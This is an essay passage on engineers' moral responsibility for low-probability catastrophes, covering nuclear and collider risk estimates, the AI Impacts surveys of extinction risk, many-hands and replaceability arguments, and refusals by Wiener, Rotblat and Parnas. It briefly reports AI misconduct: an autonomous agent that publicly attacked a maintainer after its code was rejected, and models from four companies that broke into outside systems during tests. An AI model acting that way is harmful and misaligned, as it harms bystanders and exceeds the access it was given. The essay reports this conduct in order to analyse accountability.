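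Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They compared the energy that reacting air would gain with the energy it would lose as radiation, since a reaction that always loses more than it gains must die out. They found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature, even when they assumed that nitrogen was far more reactive than seemed likely. The margin fell to a factor of about 1.6 at one extreme temperature, but no bomb then under consideration could have heated the air that much. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

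Their report gave no probability. Arthur Compton, who had led the project's Chicago laboratory, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a chance of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who had done the early calculations, denied there had ever been any such chance.

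A similar fear arose around 1999 about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some physicists thought it might create a "strangelet", a clump of unusual matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. Robert Jaffe and three colleagues reviewed the danger for the laboratory and argued that a dangerous strangelet was extremely implausible on theoretical grounds. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have caused comparable collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Another group used the survival of stars to put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation.

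The physicist Adrian Kent replied in 2004 that these limits were less comforting than they sounded. In a population of six billion, a risk of two in a billion a year means 120 expected deaths over ten years, and the most cautious limit from Jaffe's group allowed for 60,000. Both are upper limits, so the true risk could be far lower, and Jaffe's group relied mainly on theory. But Kent calculated that matching ordinary radiation policy would require a limit of about one in ten billion a year, even giving no weight to future generations. He wanted people to agree on acceptable limits before such experiments, in debates that included experts with no stake in the experiments.

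### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, found a more basic problem with very small estimates. A safety report gives the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The public needs to know the chance of catastrophe overall, which includes the possibility that the argument contains a mistake. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

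P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk is one in a thousand if it is. Then:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. For eight billion people, that is 8,000 expected deaths instead of eight, and the possibility of error accounts for nearly all of them.

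It is reasonable to assume that at least one in a thousand careful arguments fails. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and hospital staff get doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of four to eight megatons, but their model ignored what one of the ingredients, lithium-7, would do. The actual yield was fifteen megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

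The collider estimate had a flaw too. It took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because observers can exist only on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. The experiment was apparently as safe as everyone had thought, but the laboratory had relied on a faulty argument when it decided to start.

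The weakest number in the calculation is the risk if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk falls to about two in a billion, or 16 expected deaths. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying which assumption needs defending than for measuring a danger. It also helps explain why an even smaller estimate adds little reassurance. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a later and more powerful machine near Geneva, below one in 10 to the power of 40, but no human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure on its own.

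Independent arguments help much more. A 2008 review of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate, and that any that did not would keep an electric charge and so behave differently from the dangerous kind. It added that if both claims were wrong, cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. There would be reason to worry only if all three arguments were mistaken. Ord and colleagues also recommend a "red team" that tries to show that the danger is real. An engineering company could use both methods before releasing a system, at modest cost.

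Critics worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if a large enough harm makes a tiny probability matter, anyone could stop any project by imagining a larger harm. Requiring a mechanism that competent people can describe and examine rules out most such cases, including the pencil. The requirement would still have left burning nitrogen as a risk to consider, and physicists were right to check it even though it turned out to be impossible.

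Correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed can multiply a one-in-a-billion estimate by a thousand, but it changes the engineer's one per cent estimate far less. If there is an even chance that her reasoning is mistaken, and no danger if it is, her estimate falls to half a per cent and her 10,000 expected deaths fall to 5,000. She would have to doubt her reasoning much more than that for the risk to become negligible.

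### The negligence test

The legal test that weighs the burden of a precaution against the expected harm comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), an American case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) times the size of the resulting loss (L). Suppose that having no attendant adds a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is $1,000, so the owner would be negligent for not hiring an attendant at $500, but not at $2,000.

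The formula has no minimum probability, so in principle it covers unlikely disasters. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that value, the 8,000 expected deaths in the flawed-argument example come to about $104 billion. The formula would require any precaution that removed the risk for less, including cancelling the experiment if its results were worth less than that.

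The test fails for extinction, however, because courts apply it after a harm, usually on behalf of someone who has suffered one, and extinction would leave no plaintiff, court or defendant. The threat of damages therefore cannot deter anyone from risking extinction. It also deters too little for smaller catastrophes, because a company worth $1 billion can lose no more than that, whether it causes $2 billion of damage or $2 trillion.

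L also has no agreed value. If it covers only people now alive, it leaves out the loss of all later generations, which many philosophers consider the worst thing about extinction. If it covers everyone who might ever live, it becomes so large that the test requires almost any precaution, however expensive and however small the chance of harm. The test then fails at its purpose, which is to separate reasonable care from excessive care.

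*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a similar trade-off for society as a whole by examining how high a probability of catastrophe from AI a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. This comparison includes the benefits of going ahead, as supporters of the useful-tools view would want. But such a planner acts for everyone, whereas a company collects much of the gain from its own product and exposes people to a risk they never agreed to.

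The test is still useful to an engineer deciding what to do before any harm occurs, particularly when a precaution takes as little effort as writing a memo. If a catastrophe has a one in 100 chance of killing a million people, a memo with a one in 10,000 chance of preventing it would save one life in expectation.

### Counting opinions about AI

There are no data on how often advanced AI destroys civilizations, so every probability of an AI catastrophe is a judgment. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that this differs only in degree from the *Challenger* case, where the engineers had no large trials to draw on either. It also argues that people must use rough expert judgments whenever doing nothing is itself a choice. But the difference from *Challenger* is large, because those engineers had seen seals damaged on earlier flights.

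The best-known evidence is a series of surveys run since 2016 by the research group AI Impacts. The 2023 round, in which Katja Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would outperform human workers, went to 18,459 working e-mail addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and had a response rate of 15%. The latest round dates from December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 2,052 of 19,874 people (about 10%) replied, and that 1,580 remained in the analysis after the removal of people invited by mistake.

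The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, some researchers got a version about humans being unable to control advanced AI, and others got one with a time limit.

| Round and version of the question | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, general | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023, from inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
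| 2023, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2024, general | 10% | 18.3% |

Extinction through loss of control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall, yet researchers gave higher probabilities for the first. Wording can have much larger effects than this. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked others for odds in the form "1 in X", the median was about one in 15 million. Researchers may be more consistent than the public, but no duty should depend on whether their median is 5% or 10%.

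The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. The median describes a typical researcher. Anyone calculating expected harm with equal weight on each respondent's opinion should use the mean, although the most worried respondents then heavily influence the result.

Worried researchers may also be more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method by comparing it with a larger survey that had a response rate of only 4%, but a higher response rate than that does not make a sample representative. Self-selection can affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event began. On the other hand, the AI Impacts surveys probably under-represent researchers at the leading AI companies,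 because those companies now publish less.

In the 2024 round, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the question, or about 760 researchers, gave a chance of at least 10%. If the bias were so strong that everyone who did not reply thought the chance was zero, those 760 would be just under 4% of everyone invited. That would be a small minority, but still several hundred people who have published at the field's main venues.

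In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning about the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to read them. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists estimates of the risk ranging from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to between 10% and 25%, by the heads of several AI companies, who have continued to build the technology.

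Researchers agree more about what to do than about how likely disaster is. In the 2023 survey, 70% thought that society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did then, up from 49% in 2016. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a more recent survey, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one per cent can consistently support giving safety research more priority, because it requires little sacrifice compared with the harm it might prevent. Slowing or stopping development requires a much larger sacrifice, so it needs a higher probability of disaster or stronger evidence that it would work.

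The surveys are good evidence that a catastrophe from AI is foreseeable, and that is enough to give developers a duty to investigate whether their own systems could contribute to one. But the respondents were estimating the risk from all future AI, and there is no accepted way to divide their 10% among thousands of projects. An engineer who told her manager that their system had a 10% chance of ending humanity, and cited the surveys as evidence, would be misusing them. She would need to describe how this particular system might cause or contribute to a disaster, and the case for refusing to build it would depend on how well that description withstood scrutiny.

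## Responsibility when many people contribute and anyone can be replaced

Nobody knows how to divide a risk among thousands of projects, and it is not much easier to divide responsibility for it among the people on one project. If the engineer's system contributes to a catastrophe, it might seem to excuse her that hundreds of other people helped build, sell and use it, or that her employer could have hired someone else to write her part.

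### The problem of many hands

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people each contribute a small part to an outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described it in 1980 in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he rejects two obvious answers, because blaming individuals can punish people who could not have prevented the harm, and blaming only the organization treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent.

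Thompson thinks the ordinary test of responsibility works better in organizations than people assume. Under that test, a person is responsible for an outcome if her conduct was one of its causes and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance excuses her only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. It would not excuse an oil executive who should have known that crews with strong incentives to hurry were likely to skip procedures, even if he did not foresee which crew would skip which procedure.

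Thompson also recommends describing outcomes more narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused "the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill", but particular people failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, the engineer can be held responsible for a test she skipped or a doubt she kept to herself, even if she is not responsible for the whole catastrophe.

Software makes the problem worse. Since the 1970s, programmers have divided large systems into modules that other people can use without knowing how they work. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, give the example of a camera system that detects people at the edge of a power plant. It might begin as academic research, become a free downloadable model, and reach the plant through a contractor who trains it further on site. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points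 out that a danger may come from how such parts interact and appear only when someone uses the finished system. Each supplier could then truthfully say that its own part worked. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds that poor record-keeping makes it hard to trace a failure back through the chain.

AI agents lengthen the chain, because one agent can start others. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) examine an agent, running on the open-source program OpenClaw, that published a personal attack on a maintainer of a popular programming library after its code was rejected. For over a week nobody could identify the person operating the agent, and OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability.

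### Where developers place responsibility

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers, all but one of them men, who worked for companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. They consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm but usually thought that preventing it was someone else's job. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines whose customer had used the pipe for gun barrels. Another, who built translation demonstrations, thought that dealing with any bias was up to the client who would eventually offer the service. The engineers believed that people closer to the finished product had more control over its effects, but those people passed responsibility on too. A technical lead who built virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that program managers kept him away from its users.

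An earlier study found that practitioners kept rather more responsibility for themselves. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies. The practitioners said that laws, employers and clients set their goals, and that users and the machines shaped what happened after release. In between, they made technical decisions that their clients often could not understand. One said that somebody always told practitioners what to do, but "not how to do it". These technical decisions are a sensible place to start dividing responsibility, because an engineer who makes a choice nobody else can check is the natural person to answer for it.

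Newer research suggests that attitudes have changed faster than working conditions. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. In one, a researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they had noticed a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. But more than 120 of the 161 studies mentioned that companies gave ethics work less priority than other AI development. Nguyen and colleagues re-analysed 27 interviews with technical, legal and social specialists in AI. Many passages described responsibility getting lost within or between organizations, and others described practitioners who were unaware of professional guidelines such as those from ACM and IEEE.

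Developers also disagree about what accountability means. In *Algorithmic Accountability as a Virtue or a Mechanism?* (2025), an interview study of 17 developers, those who judged actions by their consequences typically saw accountability as a form of quality assurance. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), one developer said that many people shared responsibility for bias, but added that only developers who knew the data could remove the bias. Another argued that developers could not shift the blame onto their data.

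Outside experts place more of the responsibility on the developers of general-purpose models. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts who rated how responsible different groups were for addressing 24 risks. The median rating for these developers was four or five out of five on nearly all the risks, but these ratings do not settle how to divide responsibility among a developer's staff.

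The interviews had small samples and dealt mostly with bias, privacy and misuse rather than catastrophe. They are evidence of how developers think about responsibility, not of who is responsible. Still, if engineers assume that someone later in the process will catch a biased translation, they may well assume the same about a danger twenty years away.

Thompson's remedy is to give particular people the job of finding and correcting faults in the organization itself. If they fail, it is clear whom to blame. They must be independent of the managers they check but also know the organization well, and these requirements conflict because people learn most about an organization by working in it. Thompson admits that he is responding to the problem of many hands by adding more people. His remedy suggests a fairly easy duty for an engineer, which is to find out who is judging the long-run dangers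 of the whole system and to tell her manager if nobody is.

### Whether refusing changes anything

The replaceability argument holds that refusing work is pointless because someone else will do it. In full, it goes like this:

1. Work is wrong only if it causes harm.
2. My work causes harm only if there would be less harm without it.
3. If I refuse, my employer will hire someone just as good.
4. The same system will then appear at the same time, with the same dangers.
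5. My work therefore causes no harm, and I do nothing wrong by doing it.

In an article that NDTV carried in 2026, a psychologist discussing resignations from AI companies claimed that staff who quit over safety "will simply be replaced".

Thompson rejects replaceability as an excuse. If it excuses the engineer, it also excuses her replacement, who could be replaced in turn, and so on until nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had nobody else been ready to do the same. This answers the claim that she bears no blame, but it gives her little reason to refuse. To have such a reason, she needs to know what her refusal might achieve.

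Suppose that a project has 100 engineers and stalls if 20 of them refuse to work on it. One refusal usually changes nothing. It stops the project only if exactly 19 of the other 99 engineers refuse as well. If each of them independently has a probability r of refusing, the chance of this is:

P(exactly 19 refuse) = C(99, 19) × r¹⁹ × (1 − r)⁸⁰

C(99, 19) is the number of ways to choose 19 people from 99. The engineer estimates that stopping her system for good would avert 10,000 expected deaths. The expected effect of her refusing is that figure multiplied by the chance that hers is the twentieth refusal.

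| Chance that each colleague refuses | Chance that exactly 19 refuse | Expected deaths averted by her refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 1 in 3 million | 0.003 |
| 10% | 0.23% | 23 |
| 20% | 9.9% | 990 |
| 30% | 0.5% | 50 |

Her influence depends heavily on how many of her colleagues would refuse. If almost none would, her refusal would achieve almost nothing. If every number of other refusals from 0 to 99 seems equally likely to her, her refusal has a 1% chance of being decisive, and the expected effect is 100 deaths averted. The formula leaves out the possibility that her refusal would make others more likely to refuse.

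Several corrections can matter more than the original calculation. If there is a 90% chance that another company would build an equally dangerous system anyway, the 23 deaths in the second row shrink to about two. At 500 expected deaths a year, a week's delay while her employer replaced her might avert about ten more, but only if it made the period of danger a week shorter, perhaps because safety research had time to catch up, rather than just postponing it by a week.

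The replacement's skill matters too. A slower programmer would delay the project further, but a less careful one might raise the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 1.01%. That would add 100 expected deaths and outweigh the most the engineer could hope to achieve by refusing in the case shown in the second row. A conscientious engineer may therefore do more good by staying, if her job gives her any real influence over safety.

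All these figures leave out the system's benefits. If the system would save a thousand lives a year for twenty years, it would save 20,000 lives against 10,000 expected deaths, and stopping it would do more harm than good. She has to settle whether the project should stop before she can use the table to decide whether to refuse.

Being replaceable can weaken an engineer's case for refusing work, but the claim that refusing makes no difference is too simple, and it is particularly doubtful in small teams. One engineer told Widder and Nafus about a client who wanted software to track garment workers. The training videos showed them working from six in the morning until nine at night. Nobody on her team wanted the project, so they gave it low priority until the client went away.

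### Whether responsibility requires making a difference

Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that it is a mistake to ignore a chance, such as the 0.23% calculated above, just because it is small. A one-in-a-million chance of killing one person may not deserve any thought, but a nuclear engineer should certainly think about the same chance of killing a million. If every part in many reactors had a one-in-a-million chance each day of causing a catastrophe, a catastrophe would happen fairly soon.

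Responsibility is harder to explain when an act has no chance of making a difference. Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made things worse, given what the other did, yet it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit argued that they killed him together, and that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none by itself.

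To avoid blaming bystanders, Parfit limited guilt to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. But on an engineering project where any 20 people could stop the work, there is no single smallest group. Parfit noticed the same problem in a rescue where five people do a job that needs four.

Parfit also discussed harms that nobody can perceive. In one case, retold in the New Statesman, a thousand torturers each increase the pain of a thousand victims by an imperceptible amount, and together they cause agony. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed that people should not ignore such acts, and mentioned the slight effects of Chernobyl and Bhopal on large numbers of people. But she found Parfit's main arguments highly questionable. The torturers are a good model for pollution, but a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't is more like the twentieth engineer's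 vote, where what matters is a small chance of a large effect.

Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) wrote that "we never need to appeal" to the effects of what people do together. Groups make no decisions beyond those of their members, so each person should do whatever has the best expected results, given what she has reason to believe about everyone else. On this view, the calculation about the twentieth refusal already includes every consequence relevant to the engineer's decision. She can hardly ever be certain that her choice will make no difference, so the replaceability argument rarely excuses her completely.

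Other philosophers think that taking part matters in itself. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses Ben Eggleston's claim that Parfit's original position commits Parfit to this view, despite his other arguments. Christopher Kutz openly defended the view in *Complicity* (2000), arguing that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally do their part in it, whatever difference they make. His example was the bombing of Dresden in 1945. The city would still have burned if any one crew had stayed at home, but the crews who flew took part in burning it.

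Kutz's view fits the engineer better than a distant supplier. The engineer knows which project she has joined and intends to help complete it, whereas someone who wrote a free software library years earlier may share no purpose with the people now using it. But nobody on her project intends a catastrophe. She is complicit in a wrong only if going ahead is wrong, for example because her managers know of the danger and refuse to investigate it. If they have studied the risk carefully and reasonably judged it acceptable, going ahead may not be wrong, even if the disaster happens.

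Complicity also doesn't settle whether the engineer should leave. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Someone who counts only consequences will probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this missed something about a person's relation to his own actions and convictions. George may reasonably refuse, but he cannot claim that refusing makes the weapons less likely. The engineer can justify staying by saying she is more careful than her replacement would be, but then she has to actually be more careful, including when it slows the project down.

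### The argument for building first

Companies also use a version of the replaceability argument. According to the psychologist's article, AI companies reason that if they slow down, someone else will get there anyway, so it is better to arrive first as the "responsible one". This is a stronger argument than the individual engineer's excuse, because a careful company claims to make things safer, while the engineer claims only that she makes no difference.

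The best defence of the argument accepts that the technology is dangerous. If someone will soon build it anyway, a careful company that stays out leaves the important decisions to careless ones. A company that takes part can study the most capable models, which may be impossible to make safe without working on them directly. It can also show governments which precautions are practical enough to require of everyone.

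Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 5% chance. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 10%. If it enters with an even chance of arriving first, and only the first system matters, the risk falls to 7.5%. But competition may make both companies hurry. If hurrying adds three percentage points to each company's risk, the overall risk becomes 10.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. The risk is higher still if the loser of the race releases its system anyway. Even without hurrying, the chance of at least one catastrophe is then 14.5%, assuming the two risks are independent.

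The argument therefore depends on several assumptions besides the inevitability of the technology. The company must be more careful than its rivals and stay that way when it costs money. Developing the technology first must give it some way to make its rivals safer. Its own progress must not speed up those rivals enough to cancel the gain in safety.

One objection is that every competitor can make the same argument. If four companies each build because the other three will, then "someone will build it anyway" is true partly because all four believe it. One of them may be the most careful, but at most one can be, so most companies that claim to be the most careful must be mistaken. A company's confidence in its own judgment is therefore poor evidence that it is the exception. Outsiders need something they can check, such as releases the company has delayed or conditions under which it has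 committed to stop. In 2026, models from four competing companies broke into outside systems during tests, which is some reason to doubt that the companies differ greatly in care.

Parfit wrote in 1984 that someone who is acting rightly given what others do should also ask whether the group could do better, and persuade it to if she can. He described situations in which two parties do best if both choose one option, second best if both choose the other, and badly if they choose differently. Two AI companies might be in that position if holding back together would be safest, but holding back alone would leave the technology to a careless rival. Each could then be right to build if the other is building. But a company that builds because its rivals will has a weak justification if it also opposes rules that would restrain all of them.

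## Refusing the work and resigning

Norbert Wiener expected his best-known refusal to change very little. A scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company had asked him for a paper he had written for the government during the war. The government owned the paper and could supply it without him, so, as Wiener (1947) admitted in *A Scientist Rebels*, his open letter of refusal, he could "only protest pro forma". He refused because he thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and because the scientists who built the atomic bomb had handed unlimited power to the people they trusted least with it. He did not object to all military work. According to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*, he had developed a prototype automatic anti-aircraft gun during the war.

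The replaceability argument applies well to the old paper, which the company could get elsewhere. It applies less well to Wiener's promise not to publish future work that militarists might misuse, because others might not have had the same ideas soon. Unlike a private refusal, his could also influence other scientists, because he drew their attention to the letter so that they could make their own decisions if they received similar requests.

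### Rotblat's silent departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. That March, Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account*, General Leslie Groves, the project's director, said over dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. In November, James Chadwick, who led the British team, told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat immediately asked to leave. The Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* describes him as the only scientist who left wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons.

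Some of his colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany, and they told him why they stayed. Most often they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought that debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Waiting until after the test left little time for debate, because the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later.

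Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Their chief conceded that it was worthless, but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His departure therefore gave his colleagues no reason to reconsider their own work. He published his account only in 1985. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer, Brown (2025), calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than that account, though no less noble.

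Rotblat later moved into medical physics and campaigned against nuclear weapons. After the Castle Bravo test of 1954, a Japanese scientist told him what was in the dust that had fallen on a fishing boat, and he worked out from this that the bomb was far more powerful than he had told television viewers. Brown notes that Rotblat used no inside knowledge. Rotblat helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash. He met former Manhattan Project colleagues there, so a scientist did not have to leave Los Alamos early to campaign against the bomb later.

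### Parnas and the missile shield

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down Soviet missiles, widely known as Star Wars. Its computers would have to detect a launch, tell warheads from decoys, aim weapons, check what they had hit and aim again, in an attack that might last only 30 minutes. In May 1985 the SDI office asked David Parnas, a computer scientist who had helped to write software for Navy aircraft, to join a panel on these problems for $1,000 a day. He resigned on June 28, after attending one meeting. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reported that 17 pages of memorandums accompanied his resignation letter.

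Parnas argued that nobody could ever trust the SDI software. In *"Star Wars" Revisited* (2002), Bowyer explains that Parnas meant trust in the ordinary sense, like a driver's confidence that the car will start. Programs usually become reliable because people use them, find faults and fix them. Only a nuclear attack could test the SDI software realistically, and the attack would be over before anyone could correct a fault. The designers could not even know exactly what the software had to do, since that depended on how the Soviet Union chose to attack. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), Parnas argued that a country that did not trust its shield would have to keep its nuclear weapons as a deterrent, so SDI would fail in its purpose even if every line of the software happened to be correct.

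In his memorandums, Parnas also rejected several proposed solutions. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but nobody knew what the specification should be. A simulation covers only the attacks its designers have thought of. Parnas also doubted that computers could write the programs themselves. That doubt now looks wrong, but even a perfect programmer would not know what the enemy was going to do.

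Commander James Offutt, an official in the SDI office, conceded that existing methods would probably not produce reliable software, but replied that SDI was a research programme and that he had asked the panel to look for new methods. Others told the Los Angeles Times, in *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, that Parnas had judged too hastily, because nobody had yet fully developed the concept. The computer scientist John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, was sharper in a draft he kept in his files, SAILDART's *Statement on SDI* (1985). He accused the critics of "wishful thinking" and of treating difficulties as insurmountable for unscientific reasons. He added that programming errors had caused far fewer failures in the space programme than faulty hardware had.

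The space programme was a poor comparison because NASA could delay a launch at the last second, whereas the president could not ask the Soviet Union to postpone a war. Parnas gave this answer when the panel's chairman, Danny Cohen, brought up the space shuttle in a debate at MIT later that year. The accusation about motives did not fit Parnas well either. He had worked on weapons for years and told Mohr he had no objection to weapons development in general.

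Charles Seitz, who stayed on the panel, had a better technical answer. He argued at MIT that designers could divide the system into a hierarchy of modules, which would be easier to build and test separately. The panel had concluded that the software's feasibility depended much more on the system's overall design than on programming technique. Bowyer summarizes the exchange, with some simplification: Parnas said nobody could test the system, and Seitz replied that somebody could build it. Bowyer thinks Seitz did not refute Parnas, and that seems right. Modules make many faults easier to find, but testing them separately does not show how the whole system would respond to an attack that nobody has imagined.

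Parnas's argument is less convincing for smaller threats. Bowyer observes that most people who accept it for tens of thousands of Soviet warheads still think a defence against a handful of missiles might work, because engineers could build in a lot of spare capacity. If they are right, a defence can sometimes be trusted even when its designers don't know the enemy's plans. But in the roughly fifteen years before Bowyer wrote, 6 of 20 American attempts to hit a missile in flight had succeeded, and none of the targets had used serious evasive measures.

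### Whether taking the money was wrong

Many computer scientists accepted everything Parnas said about the software and still took SDI money. Parnas (1987), in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, recalled that scientists who knew Reagan's shield was not real kept telling him "but it is good for my laboratory". He had letters from old friends who thought any way of getting more money for their research was legitimate.

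Parnas thought this was wrong for a professional, and subtitled his 1988 essay *SDI* "A Violation of Professional Responsibility". *Peace Magazine*, which interviewed him in 1987, reported that he believed the programme was misleading the public and did not want to take part in a fraud. According to Stanford's *Obligations*, he concluded from the experience that professionals are responsible for their own actions, may not ignore ethical standards, and must make sure they are solving a real problem instead of just pleasing their superiors.

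His colleagues' position was more respectable than the remark about laboratories suggests. Research on large, reliable programs would be useful to hospitals and telephone companies even if the shield never worked. If the government was going to spend the money anyway, some of it might as well pay for good science. And a researcher who told the SDI office that its goal was out of reach would not be deceiving the office.

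Parnas answered the point about good science in one of the essays he wrote on resigning, arguing that military funding was an inefficient way to support software research. Someone could honestly disagree with that claim about value for money. The charge of fraud depends on who paid and what they expected. Offutt knew about the doubts, but taxpayers had heard the president describe a shield. Parnas had written in his letter that scientists and engineers had a duty to say they had "no technological magic", and that the president and the public should know it. On that view, a researcher who explained the problem only to the SDI office had not told the people who mattered most.

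Scientists who organized a boycott of SDI funding added a political argument. In their pledge, reproduced in the Online Ethics Center's *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, they warned researchers who opposed the programme that taking part would lend it their institutions' names and help it win support in Congress. Kogut reports in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that nearly 7,000 researchers signed, including almost 60% of the combined faculties of the top 20 American physics departments. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, shared their concern about SDI but objected to scientists pressing one another over whose money to accept. He thought academic life, which depends on colleagues judging each other's work, suffers when they start judging who funds it.

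The best case against Parnas is that SDI might have been useful policy even if the shield could not work. Some of Reagan's defenders say that the Soviet effort to respond to SDI helped bring down the Soviet Union. But the programme could have had that effect only while the Soviet government took the shield seriously, which is hard to combine with telling the American public that it could not work. An engineer who thinks such a bluff is justified has to accept that she is helping to mislead the people paying for it.

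Parnas's reasoning only partly applies to the engineer who worries about a one-in-a-hundred risk. He thought SDI could never do what its sponsors promised, whereas she expects her system to work and to do a lot of good. She would be in his position only if her employer told the public that the system was safe and used her work or her name to support the claim.

### Researchers who left AI companies

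AI researchers who have publicly resigned since 2023 have given quite different reasons. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most current AI, left Google in May 2023, at 75, so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how it would affect Google. He said the company had acted very responsibly. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't.

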